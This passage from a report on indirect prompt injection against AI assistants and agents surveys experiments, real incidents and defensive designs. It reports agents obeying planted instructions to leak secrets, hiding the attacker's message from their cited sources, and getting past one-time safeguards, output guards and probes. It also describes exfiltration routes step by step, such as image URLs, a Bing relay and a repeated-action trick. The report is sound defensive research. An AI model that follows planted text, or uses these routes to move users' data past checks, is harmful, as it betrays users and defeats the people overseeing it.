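These averages depend heavily on the researchers' choice of wording. One page that always worked on gpt-4o never worked on gpt-4o-mini, and another worked 85% of the time on gpt-4o-mini but never on gpt-4o. When Rahman and Kim paraphrased one of their most successful pages five times, the success rate on gpt-4o ranged from 0% to 100% and averaged 52%. They calculated that an attacker who tried three such paraphrases would have a 96% chance of at least one success. But 13 pages they wrote from scratch around new pretexts failed in all 130 attempts. An attacker therefore benefits most from obtaining a page that already works, because it is easy to vary.

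#### Why the rewording worked

Rahman and Kim deleted the confidentiality rule from gpt-4o's instructions and repeated the tests. They wanted to find out whether the model had recognised that it was breaking the rule and been persuaded to do so, or had never connected the attacker's request with the rule.

The openly worded attacks still never worked without the rule, so something else must have stopped them. The model seems to have ignored them because they had nothing to do with summarising a page. The rewritten attacks worked 38.1% of the time without the rule and 31.9% with it. That gap means little, since the same test with the rule had given 40% on another occasion. Rahman and Kim concluded that the model was confusing data with instructions, the weakness that Greshake and colleagues had described in 2023. It followed the planted request because it looked like part of its task.

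One short rule made little difference in the experiment, but another might do better. When the researchers forbade the agent to pass on the secret "in any form", the rewritten attacks failed in all 120 attempts. When the rule listed specific forbidden actions but left out that phrase, 48.8% succeeded. A developer who relies on such a rule has to hope that the model will apply it to requests nobody thought of.

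The test was also much simpler than real work. The agent made only one decision and never had a legitimate reason to use the secret. All six models were old by August 2026. When Rahman and Kim tried some of the pages on the ChatGPT product, none of 48 attempts produced a leak. They could not tell whether a different model, a filter or something else had stopped the attacks, and they checked only whether the secret appeared in ChatGPT's reply. The 100% figures are therefore weak evidence about current assistants, but they do show that a model can pass every openly worded test and still be easily tricked into leaking a secret.

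#### A separate inspector

Rahman and Kim also asked gpt-4o-mini to act only as an inspector and decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 pages they gave it from the rewritten set and none of the clean ones. Yet the same model had leaked the secret in most of its tests with those pages when it was acting as an agent and summarising them.

The researchers regard 100% as the best result such an inspector could achieve, because they had told it exactly what to look for. They did not adapt their attacks to the inspector, whereas Nasr and colleagues had adapted theirs to other classifiers.

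### Instructions that appear after the check

A text filter can miss words inside pictures. It can also miss instructions that become readable only when the assistant processes the material, which may happen after the filter has checked it. TechRadar's *This popular AI agent could be hacked by a single email* describes an example involving Manus, an AI agent that can connect to a user's Gmail account.

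The security company Salt Labs sent an email with a hidden instruction, and Manus recognised it and warned the user. Salt Labs then sent an email containing simple code in a rarely used notation. Manus ran the code on its own servers while trying to decode the email, and warned the user only afterwards. The code was a harmless test, and Salt Labs says the method no longer works.

### What the user sees

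Most users judge an assistant by its answer, and in a well-designed theft the answer is correct. The assistant may also leave the attacker's message out of its sources, as Copilot did after the EchoLeak email included an instruction not to mention the email. The only visible trace may be a picture that fails to load.

eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn* describes a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a user uploads a document to ChatGPT for a summary. Hidden text in the document tells ChatGPT to search the user's connected Google Drive for secrets such as API keys, and to put what it finds in the web address of an image. The user does nothing unusual before or after uploading the file.

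Planted text can also change the answer itself. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney describes a laboratory test at the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text in an email altered an assistant's summaries. ReversingLabs, another security company, notes that the reader got no sign of the tampering. The assistant had no protection against planted instructions, so a commercial product might have done better. No data was stolen in the test, but it shows why users cannot rely on a summary to reveal that something is wrong with an email.

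People ask for a summary to avoid reading the original messages, so they may miss planted text. If the text is white on a white background, they won't see it even if they read the email.

### What the security team sees

Security teams look for signs of an intruder, such as a login from an unfamiliar country, an employee's account trying to open files it has no permission to read, or a program contacting a suspicious site. An attacker who steals data through an assistant may leave none of these signs.

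#### Actions under the user's own name

An assistant usually works with the permissions of the person using it. In the invented theft from the furniture maker, the purchasing manager's assistant searched her mail, opened a negotiating plan and sent an email. If the company's systems recorded only the account behind each action, all three would appear under her name. She had permission to take these actions, and she often does such things herself.

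A more useful log would separate what the user did from what the assistant did for her. It would also record the prompt the model received before each tool call and the origin of every passage in it. An investigator could then see that the attacker's note was in the prompt when the assistant opened the plan. But the log would become another store of confidential documents that the company has to protect.

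Even a complete log doesn't show which passage caused the action. The manager's question, the supplier's quote and the attacker's note were all in the same prompt, and any of them might have led the model to look for the negotiating plan. The investigator could run the assistant with and without the suspect passage and compare what it does, as Rahman and Kim did to count thefts.

#### Different behaviour each time

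That comparison takes many runs, because the results vary from run to run. Rahman and Kim ran the same set of 160 attacks on gpt-4o twice with the same settings. The agent leaked the secret 64 times in one run and 51 times in the other.

An investigator can easily clear a malicious email by mistake, because a planted instruction may work only some of the time. Suppose the instruction works once in ten attempts, and the investigator gives the email to the assistant five times in a safe copy of the system. There is a 59% chance that nothing happens in any of the five attempts. The investigator would need 29 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the theft at least once. These figures assume that the copy is accurate, but the theft may also have depended on the user's exact question, other messages in the mailbox, or a version of the model that the provider has since replaced.

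#### Traffic to trusted services

Stolen data often leaves through a service the company already trusts, such as Teams in EchoLeak. The leak that Willison recorded in January 2026 involved Superhuman, an email product. According to PromptArmor, which found the flaw, the theft began when a user asked for a summary of recent mail. An instruction in one email made the assistant submit the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical messages, to the attacker's Google Form. Many companies use Google Forms every day, so a request to that service would not stand out. Superhuman fixed the flaw quickly.

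A company can also search outgoing data for its secrets. Rahman and Kim built a guard that blocked any message containing the secret unless it was going to the trusted address. They then had the planted page tell gpt-4o to disguise the secret before sending it. These attacks worked 56.7% of the time without the guard and 50% of the time with it. Radware had suspected that disguised data got past a similar check in its attack on ChatGPT.

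The researchers improved the guard to undo all the disguises they had tried, and none of those attacks got through. They then tried three disguises the new guard had not been built to undo, and one got the secret out every time. The other two failed because the model did not produce a usable result, not because the guard caught them.

#### Flaws that nobody announces

After a vendor fixes a flaw, its customers need to know the flaw existed before they can search old records for signs that someone used it. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that the companies paid researchers for finding flaws in AI agents but did not list the flaws in the public CVE catalogue or issue security advisories. Scanning software that looks for known CVEs would therefore not warn anyone still running an old version, and security teams would have no description of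 the attack to compare with their logs.

### Ten malicious documents in a million

Suppose a large company's assistants read one million documents a day, ten of which contain planted instructions. A filter that catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones would, on an average day, catch 9.5 of the ten attacks and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

The share of alarms that are real is

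*c* × *m* / (*c* × *m* + *f* × *h*)

where *m* and *h* are the numbers of malicious and harmless documents, *c* is the share of malicious documents that the filter catches, and *f* is the share of harmless documents that it flags. Here the result is about 0.095%, or one real attack in every 1,050 alarms. If a person needed five minutes to check each alarm, the company would need more than 100 people working full time, and they would almost always find nothing.

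Catching more attacks hardly changes this, because nearly all the alarms come from harmless documents.

| Attacks caught | Harmless documents flagged | Real attacks found each day | False alarms each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 10,000 |
| 100% | 1% | 10 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 0.001% | 9.5 | 10 |

Only the last filter produces alarms that are worth checking one by one, and it takes a very large test to show that a filter is that good. If a filter raises no false alarms on *n* harmless documents, we can be 95% confident only that its true false-alarm rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 harmless documents without a single false alarm. A test with no false alarms on a few hundred documents leaves open a rate of around 1%.

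The company could block every flagged document, but then employees' assistants would miss 10,000 legitimate documents a day. It could instead run a second filter on the flagged documents, which would leave a manageable set of about 100 false alarms and nine real attacks if that filter had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a harmless email that lists steps for the reader to carry out may well confuse both filters.

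### Signals inside the model

A filter usually judges text from the outside. Some researchers have tried to detect attacks from the model's internal calculations instead. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a new vector for every token, called a hidden state. A probe is a simple formula that researchers train to read one fact from a hidden state:

score = **w** · **h** + *b*

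Here **h** is the hidden state, **w** is a list of weights learned from examples, and *b* is a constant. A high score means the model has probably just read a planted instruction.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested probes on eight open models, ranging from two billion weights to 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3). They ran agents based on these models through AgentDojo's simulated tasks and read the hidden state just before each reply. They trained each probe on eight combinations of task area, attack and agent instructions, then tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new.

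The researchers measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen case with a planted instruction higher than a randomly chosen case without one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. The eight probes scored between 0.934 and 0.979. These scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers used the test results to choose the best layer to report for each model.

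The signal was often present in models that went on to obey the attacker. Dong and colleagues read the written reasoning of agents at 634 points where a probe had detected a planted instruction. When the agents failed, they usually either never considered the risk or recognised it and carried on. The researchers therefore tried adding a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. The table shows the results for six models on some of AgentDojo's hardest cases.

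| Model | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, with probe and warning | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, with probe and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 66.8% |
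| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.8% |

Adding the warning to every reply stopped about as many attacks but usually interfered more with ordinary work, so the probe was useful for deciding when to warn. Its advantage over simpler measures varied. On Qwen3.5-27B, attaching a safety reminder to every tool result cut the attack success rate to 0.1% without any probe, but on Qwen3-8B the rate was 18.2% with the same reminder.

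Only the provider can read the hidden states of a closed model. Dong and colleagues found a possible way around this by running other models' conversations through Qwen3-8B and probing its hidden states instead. This probe did about as well as each model's own probe. They tested this only with open models and did not test pictures or sound.

#### What a probe detects

A probe can score well for the wrong reason. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, trained one on a model that works from screenshots of web pages. It distinguished pages with a malicious banner from clean pages almost perfectly (0.998 on the same scale). They then replaced the words in the banner with scrambled text of the same length, font and colour. The probe could not tell the malicious banners from the scrambled ones (0.489, about the same as guessing), so it had apparently learned to detect banners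 rather than attacks. The comparison used only 20 examples of each kind and could have missed a modest difference.

Dong and colleagues responded to this warning by training their probe on sets of different sizes. When trained on few examples, the probe did much better on those than on new cases, which suggests that it relied on accidental features. The gap narrowed as they added examples. The Qwen3-8B probe also scored 0.965 on cases from two other benchmarks, so it had learned more than the peculiarities of AgentDojo.

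#### Attackers who adapt to the probe

Dong and colleagues tried two adaptive attacks on two of the models. In one, a language model kept rewriting the planted text until the agent obeyed it. In the other, they added a single fixed sentence telling the model not to represent the attack internally. The probes still scored between 0.956 and 1.000. But the researchers acknowledge that neither attack was optimised to evade the probes, which is what an attacker who knew about them would try.

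*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included that kind of attacker a month later. In five open models, a probe could detect an attack from the first layer onwards, but the layers that determined whether the model obeyed came much later. A probe on those later layers was also less affected by simple disguises such as altered spelling. Most of the experiments used attacks typed by the user, so the results may not apply fully to instructions planted in documents.

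One probe, set to wrongly flag 5% of harmless inputs, caught every attack until the attacker optimised against it, and then caught 48%. A classifier that read only the text caught 63% at the same false-alarm rate. If a company's assistants read a million documents a day, that rate would produce about 50,000 false alarms daily.

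## 2025–2026: Designs that assume the model will be deceived

Marking, training and filtering all try to keep planted instructions from working, but Nasr and colleagues showed that a patient attacker often gets past them. From 2025, more developers assumed that a planted instruction would sometimes mislead the model, and they built the surrounding software so that a misled model could do little harm.

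Eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft and other organisations argued for this approach in June 2025. As Willison (2025) reported in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, their designs deliberately stop agents from carrying out arbitrary tasks. This makes the agents less useful, but the researchers consider the trade-off worthwhile. Much of the later work is about how much usefulness is lost.

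### Removing one of the three conditions

A developer can prevent the theft by taking away any one of Willison's three conditions: private data, outsiders' text or a way to send data out. Under Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, an agent may have at most two of three properties within one session:

- it processes input that may come from an attacker;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
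- it can change things or communicate with the outside.

The last property is broader than Willison's third condition because it includes actions such as making a payment or deleting a file, so the rule also covers attacks that don't steal data. If a task requires all three properties, Meta says the agent should not work unsupervised, and a person should normally approve its actions.

Meta's main example is an assistant that manages someone's inbox. Any one of four limits stops an attacker from stealing data, whatever the attacker writes. The developer can let the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, keep it away from real private data, let it send mail only to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before it is sent.

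The choice of restriction depends on the product. In Meta's examples, a travel assistant needs both the web and the user's personal details, so it has to ask before every booking or payment. A research assistant that browses freely uses a browser where the user isn't logged in to anything. An agent that changes code on a company's internal systems reads only material from authors the company trusts.

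An agent's permissions can also change during a session. It might start by searching the web with no access to private data, then open internal documents after the software has cut off its outside communication. That communication has to stay off for the rest of the session, because a planted instruction from the web may still be in the prompt.

The rule is easy to apply in theory, but it relies on the developer to recognise input from outsiders. Outsiders had written parts of Google's server logs and Salesforce's list of sales leads, even though both were a company's own records. Meta also concedes that some of the most wanted products don't fit the rule, such as an agent that works in the background with nobody available to approve its actions.

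### Lockdown Mode

Since February 2026, ChatGPT has had an optional setting, Lockdown Mode, that removes most of the ways data can leave. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as intended for a small group of people who face advanced attacks, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. OpenAI first offered it on its plans for large companies, education and healthcare, where an administrator turns it on, and extended it on 4 June to personal accounts and to smaller companies that sign up by themselves.

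Lockdown Mode turns off Deep Research, Agent Mode, pictures in answers, file downloads and live connections to other services. It also blocks network access from Canvas, ChatGPT's workspace for writing and code. The user can still browse, but only through copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so no request reaches a site that an attacker controls. ShadowLeak would have failed in Lockdown Mode because it needed Deep Research to open the attacker's page.

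Lockdown Mode does not keep planted instructions away from the model. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI that a stored copy of a web page may still contain them. The user could therefore still get a false answer.

Company administrators can also leave chosen apps running, because some work depends on them, and choose which actions each app may take. An app that can post a message could leak data, so the protection then depends on the administrator's choices. People who turn on the full setting lose much of ChatGPT's ability to act as an agent. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting.

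### CaMeL: planning before reading

Turning off email stops the purchasing manager's assistant from sending her negotiating plan to a stranger, but also from sending a price list to a customer. To tell the two emails apart, the software has to track individual pieces of data. CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), published in 2025 by researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, does this.

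CaMeL builds on a design that Willison proposed in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), which divides the assistant between two models. The planner model has the tools but never sees outside text, which goes to a reader model that has no tools. If the reader model summarises an email, the planner receives only a name for the summary, such as "summary 1", and can tell the software to display the text with that name. A planted instruction can mislead the reader model, but that model can't act on it.

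The CaMeL paper describes a gap in this arrangement. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can make the model that reads them return a different address. The planner's plan is still correct, but the software sends the document to the attacker.

Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how CaMeL closes the gap:

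1. The planner receives only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, a programming language. The program contains every step of the task.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a model, runs the program and makes all the tool calls.
3. When a step needs a fact from an email or document, the interpreter passes the text to the reader, which has to answer in a fixed form, such as a single email address.
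4. The interpreter attaches a label to every value. The label records where the value came from and who may receive it. A value that the software works out from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a rule for that tool, and then allows the call, refuses it or asks the user.

The planner never receives the contents of emails and files, so a company could use a large outside model as the planner and run a smaller model on its own computers to read them. The planner's provider would then never receive the company's private documents.

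#### A planted address

In an invented example, a purchasing manager tells her AI assistant, "Send our negotiating plan to Ines in the Linz office. Her address is in the email about the spring order." An attacker has sent the manager an email about the spring order that says Ines has a new address and gives his own.

The planner writes a program with four steps: find the mail about the spring order, extract Ines's address, open the negotiating plan, and send the plan to the address. The reader believes the attacker's message and returns his address. It is a valid email address, so the fixed form doesn't help. Before the last step, the interpreter has these two values:

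| Value | Where it came from | Who may receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiating plan | The company's shared files | The manager, Ines and Paul |
| Address for Ines | An email from an outside sender | The manager and that sender |

The company's rule for the email tool is that every recipient must be allowed to receive the contents. The attacker's address isn't on the plan's list, so the interpreter refuses to send the email. The check never uses the wording of the attacker's message, so a more convincing message wouldn't have helped him. If he had also asked for the customer contracts, that request would have failed, because the reader can't search for files and the planner had already finished its program.

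A stricter rule might also require the address to come from a trusted source. That would stop this email too, but it would interrupt the manager whenever she asked the assistant to take a genuine address from a customer's message.

#### What CaMeL costs

Later tests also show that CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, but that it completes far fewer of the user's own tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL's published code, which completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. In *Kairos* (2026), CaMeL completed 38.0% of ordinary tasks on one model and 40.4% on another, and at most 0.4% of attacks worked.

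Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a much higher figure of 67%, but the source they cite for it is an unrelated paper. The lower figures are also open to doubt because they come from people presenting rival designs, who had reason to show CaMeL's drawbacks and may not have run its code as well as possible.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) suggests that CaMeL's rules cause most of its drop in completed tasks. With the rules turned off, CaMeL completed about as many tasks as the study's own agent. With them on, it completed 18 of 48, roughly half as many. Some tasks require a data transfer that no safe rule would permit, so a better model wouldn't help.

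Checking each tool call only when it is about to happen also wastes work. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of a security team whose rules require approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. If the plan omits the approval, CaMeL detects this only at the last step, after the agent has done all the analysis. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs and has the planner fix any violations. The check will sometimes reject a safe plan because it has to allow for every path the program might take.

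### FIDES: labels without a fixed plan

CaMeL's planner has to write the whole program before anybody reads anything. Microsoft's FIDES lets the model choose each step after the previous one, as most agents do, and applies labels along the way. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use one label for who may read a piece of data and another for who could have written it. When the agent combines two pieces, *x* and *y*, the labels combine as well:

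readers(*x* and *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x* and *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

The symbol ∩ keeps only the people on both lists, and ∪ keeps everyone on either list. If the manager, Ines and Paul may read the negotiating plan, and the manager, Ines and a lawyer may read a contract, then only the manager and Ines may read a summary of both. The list of possible writers never shrinks as sources are combined, so including one stranger's email makes the whole summary untrusted.

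FIDES can enforce two rules. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted text influenced the choice, and it may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

Under these rules, once an ordinary agent has read one email from a stranger, everything it does afterwards counts as untrusted, and it can't send or change anything for the rest of the session. FIDES avoids this by storing an untrusted result and giving the model only a name for it, as in Willison's design. The model can pass the stored text to a tool, or have a separate model without tools summarise it.

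Sometimes the agent has to know what the text says before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then ask the separate model a question, such as whether an email asks for a meeting, and accept only "yes" or "no". An attacker can falsify the answer but can't use it to pass an instruction to the agent. The developer can decide to accept this small influence.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, without the yes-or-no feature, which few of those tasks need. With the rules off, 152 attacks worked against a plain agent and 21 against FIDES, so hiding the text wasn't enough by itself. With the rules on, no attacks worked against either agent. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues inspected them and found that none was a real breach.

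The table shows how many of the user's tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it. The last column gives the share of tasks in which the agent must see a tool's output before it can choose the next step.

| Area | Plain agent, no rules | Plain agent, rules on | FIDES, rules on | Next step depends on a tool's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
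| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same rules. Without those rules, the basic agent completed 84% of tasks on average across the four areas, compared with 50% for FIDES. Better models may reduce some of this loss. GPT-4o often confused the names of stored results, and replacing it with OpenAI's reasoning model o1 raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

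### AgentSys: keeping outside text out of the main prompt

A planted instruction usually stays in the prompt until the task is finished, so the model reads it again before every step. *AgentSys* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on an undefended agent. In tasks with four tool calls, the attack worked 60.5% of the time when the planted text arrived with the first result, 15.4% with the second, 5.9% with the third and 0% with the fourth.

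AgentSys gives each tool result to a separate worker, a model with its own prompt. Before the main agent calls a tool, it lists the fields the worker should return, such as names and email addresses. The worker reads the result and fills in the fields. The software passes the answer to the main agent only if it is in a valid format, and the main agent never receives the original text.

A worker can also use tools. If one of its calls could send or change something, another model compares the call with the user's request and allows or blocks it. The checking model sees the request and a list of the calls so far, but none of the retrieved text, so an attacker's text can't reach it directly. If it blocks a call, a separate model deletes anything in the retrieved text that resembles an instruction, and the worker tries again.

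Wen and colleagues tested AgentSys and CaMeL on the same small model. The table also includes the FIDES results, which are not directly comparable because Costa and colleagues used a stronger model and reported a count of attacks instead of a rate.

| Design | Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, with defence | Attacks that worked, no defence | Attacks that worked, with defence |
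|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 30.0% | 30.7% | 0% |
| AgentSys | GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 64.4% | 30.7% | 0.8% |
| FIDES | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | 152 attacks | 0 attacks |

AgentSys does not appear to make the agent less useful, though it uses about four times as many tokens as an undefended agent. CaMeL used more than seven times as many. Most of the protection comes from the separation. Even without the checking and cleaning models, 2.2% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 56.1% of tasks.

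AgentSys also gives a weaker assurance than CaMeL and FIDES, which refuse transfers based on their labels. AgentSys has no rule about who may receive what. A field meant for a name can still contain an instruction, and nothing checks the main agent's own tool calls. The model that checks the workers can also make mistakes. When an automated attacker kept rewriting the planted text, attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time overall and 6.9% in banking. Nasr and colleagues broke defences with similarly low rates, so these figures are better read as a minimum.

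Other evidence suggests that restricting an agent's actions holds up better than filtering its input. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five defences against an attacker that learns only whether each attempt worked. All five had almost completely stopped the fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini, but the new attacker broke through every one except Progent, which limits an agent to the tool calls that the user's request needs. Even so, Wen and colleagues measured a 7.2% success rate against Progent with a fixed attack.

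### Asking a person

Most of these designs ask the user when the software can't decide. Under Meta's rule, a person approves the actions of an agent that has all three properties, and CaMeL can ask the user before it sends anything to an unknown address. The user knows whether she wanted the email sent, which no label records.

But people stop reading approval requests. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 30 times a day, and one request in 3,000 comes from an attack. The user would correctly say yes for an average of 100 working days before seeing a request she should refuse. The CaMeL paper names user fatigue as one of the system's limits. Willison points out that fatigue affects careful people too, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message while jet-lagged. Meta lists blind confirmation among the ways its own rule can fail.

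Asking users for approval less often helps. Tallam and Miller propose letting an agent read harmless data freely, asking for a quick confirmation when untrusted data would change something in the user's own files, and requiring stronger approval for payments and outgoing email. They did not test this on users. Labeling data with who may read it could reduce the requests further, because the software would need to ask only before sending data to anyone else.

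The wording of the question also matters. A manager learns nothing useful from "Allow the assistant to use email?", but "Send the negotiating plan to this address, which comes from an outside sender's message?" gives her a reason to stop. Software should write the question from the labels, since a misled model could describe the theft as routine.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A developer can also restrict where an agent may connect, without tracking each piece of data. Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, generally doesn't need access to the whole internet, so its users can list the sites it may contact and the kinds of request it may make. OpenAI labels the setting that gives Codex network access "Elevated Risk".

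Meta suggests a narrower limit for its travel assistant, which may open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it put together itself. This prevents the agent from adding stolen text to an address. It could still choose among several addresses, and in CamoLeak the order of the requests was enough to spell out private text. Such limits have to cover every way data can leave, and some that vendors had already built failed in 2026.

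### What a misled model can still do

**The assistant can give a false answer.** FIDES as tested checks tool calls, not replies to the user. Costa and colleagues note that an email could make the separate model produce an empty summary, which their rules would allow the assistant to pass on. A planted sentence could also appear in the summary as advice. Tallam and Miller imagine one that tells the reader to forward the file to an outside address. If the user forwards it herself, the rules on the assistant's tools don't apply.

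**It can send data to the wrong colleague.** If the attacker's message had given Paul's address as Ines's, the interpreter would have sent the plan to Paul, because he is allowed to read it. This is harmless when few people have access. But if a company lets all its staff and several contractors open a folder, the rule allows the interpreter to send the folder's contents to any of them.

An attack can exploit a wrong label. Costa and colleagues marked every field that AgentDojo's attacks use as untrusted, so their labels were guaranteed to be right for those attacks. A company has to work out which fields a stranger can write in and write a rule for every tool. Tallam and Miller expect the rules to become inconsistent in companies with hundreds of tools. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still finds such policies hard to think through.

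An agent can leak private data through its actions. The labels in FIDES track data that the agent copies, but not what an observer could infer from the steps it chooses. Tallam and Miller give the example of a program that fetches a web page as many times as a secret number, so whoever runs the site could learn the number by counting visits. In CaMeL, an attacker can't order such a program and would have to wait for a user's request that produces one. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter guarantee, but it would effectively forbid almost every outside call once the agent had read anything private.

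#### When the text has to decide

All these designs struggle most with tasks in which the user wants outside text to determine what the agent does next. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, the user often asks the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. FIDES deliberately blocks many of these tasks because the file is untrusted.

Ma and colleagues sorted requests by how much the user leaves open. Some users specify the action and all its details, some specify the action but leave details such as the amount to a document, and some tell the agent to do whatever the document says. Attacks succeeded much more often with the last kind of request. People often leave details or whole decisions to an agent, which is much of the reason for using one.

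Benchmarks with few open-ended tasks make the defences look more useful than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) compared five defences on AgentDojo and on its own, more open-ended tasks. On the open-ended tasks, every defended GPT-4o agent completed far fewer than the undefended one.

The agent in *The LLMbda Calculus* lets developers make exceptions by declaring that a particular piece of untrusted data is fit for a particular use. It completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules turned on, but the exceptions also let some attacks through. If the manager tells her assistant to pay an attached invoice, she wants the payment to depend on a stranger's document. The software can refuse, ask her, or pay and risk that the invoice is forged.

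## 2026: New leaks in products already patched

Vendors have usually responded to a reported theft by closing the exit route the data took. Microsoft did this with Bing Chat in 2023 and apparently with Copilot in 2024. Its assistants are a good test of this approach because several research teams kept attacking them after each repair.

Microsoft uses the name Copilot for more than one product. Copilot Personal is for private users, while Microsoft 365 Copilot searches a company's mail, files and meetings. Fixing a leak in one doesn't necessarily fix it in the other.

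### Reprompt

In January 2026 the data security company Varonis disclosed an attack on Copilot Personal that it called Reprompt. A link to Copilot could contain a question that was submitted automatically when someone clicked the link. An attacker could write that question and email the link to a victim. The link led to a genuine Microsoft page, and Copilot treated the attacker's words as the victim's own request.

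Training a model to give text from tools the lowest priority doesn't help here, because the attacker's text arrives as the user's message.

The Hacker News' *Researchers Reveal Reprompt Attack Allowing Single-Click Data Exfiltration From Microsoft Copilot* (2026) reports that Copilot's safeguard against leaking data applied only to the first request, so the researchers told Copilot to carry out each action twice. They also told it to keep fetching new instructions from their server. The server could then choose each question based on the previous answer, for example by asking for more sensitive details once it had learned the victim's industry.

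In the researchers' test, the attack obtained the user's name, location and details of events from the chat history, according to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026). The attack continued after the user closed the chat, and security software on the computer did not detect it.

An investigator who found the link afterwards would learn little from it, because it contained only the opening instruction. The questions that extracted the data came later from the attacker's server.

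Varonis reported the flaw in August 2025 and Microsoft patched it in January 2026, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Reprompt did not affect Microsoft 365 Copilot, but five months later Varonis published an attack on that product that began the same way.

### SearchLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot has a search page for a company's email, meetings and documents. Varonis' *SearchLeak*, published on 15 June 2026, describes how a link to that page could contain a question, which Copilot followed as an instruction instead of just searching for the words. The researchers were surprised that this worked in the version for companies, which they had expected to be better protected.

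The attack required one click and combined three flaws:

1. The victim clicks a link to Microsoft's own site. The text in the link tells Copilot to find an email and put its title in the web address of a picture.
2. Copilot writes its answer, including the picture. Microsoft's software converts answers to plain text so that the browser won't load anything in them, but it did so only once the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer while Copilot was still writing it, and requested the picture before the conversion took place.
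3. Microsoft's content security policy stops the browser from contacting the attacker's server, but it allows Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing can search for pictures similar to one at a given address, and it fetches that picture itself. The browser therefore contacted Bing, and Bing contacted the attacker's server using the address that contained the email's title.

Many services put a one-time login code in the subject line of an email. Someone who already had the victim's password for such a service could request a code, use the link to steal it from the subject line, and break into the account. Varonis said the attack could also reach the contents of emails, calendar entries, and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's file storage services.

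The delayed conversion and the Bing relay were old kinds of web flaw. Varonis points out that each would have been much less useful without the planted question, which let an outsider decide what Copilot wrote. It recommends making answers safe before the browser displays any part of them, and checking every approved site for functions that fetch addresses supplied by a user. It also advises people to inspect links before clicking, which is harder here because the link really leads to Microsoft and only its length and the text at the end look odd.

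Varonis does not say when it reported SearchLeak. Microsoft reserved CVE-2026-42824, the flaw's number in the public catalogue, on 30 April and published the record on 4 June. The repair may therefore have taken at least five weeks, though companies can reserve numbers before they need them.

#### How severe was it?

Microsoft rated SearchLeak critical, but its published severity scores range from 6.5 to 10 out of 10. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reproduces the record of 4 June, which has a score of 6.5 and lists user interaction as required. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) reproduces a copy from later that month, which has a score of 7.5 and lists no user interaction. The other ratings behind the two scores are identical, so the difference comes entirely from whether the victim has to click. STAR Labs' copy also describes a different programming error, which suggests that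 somebody revised the record.

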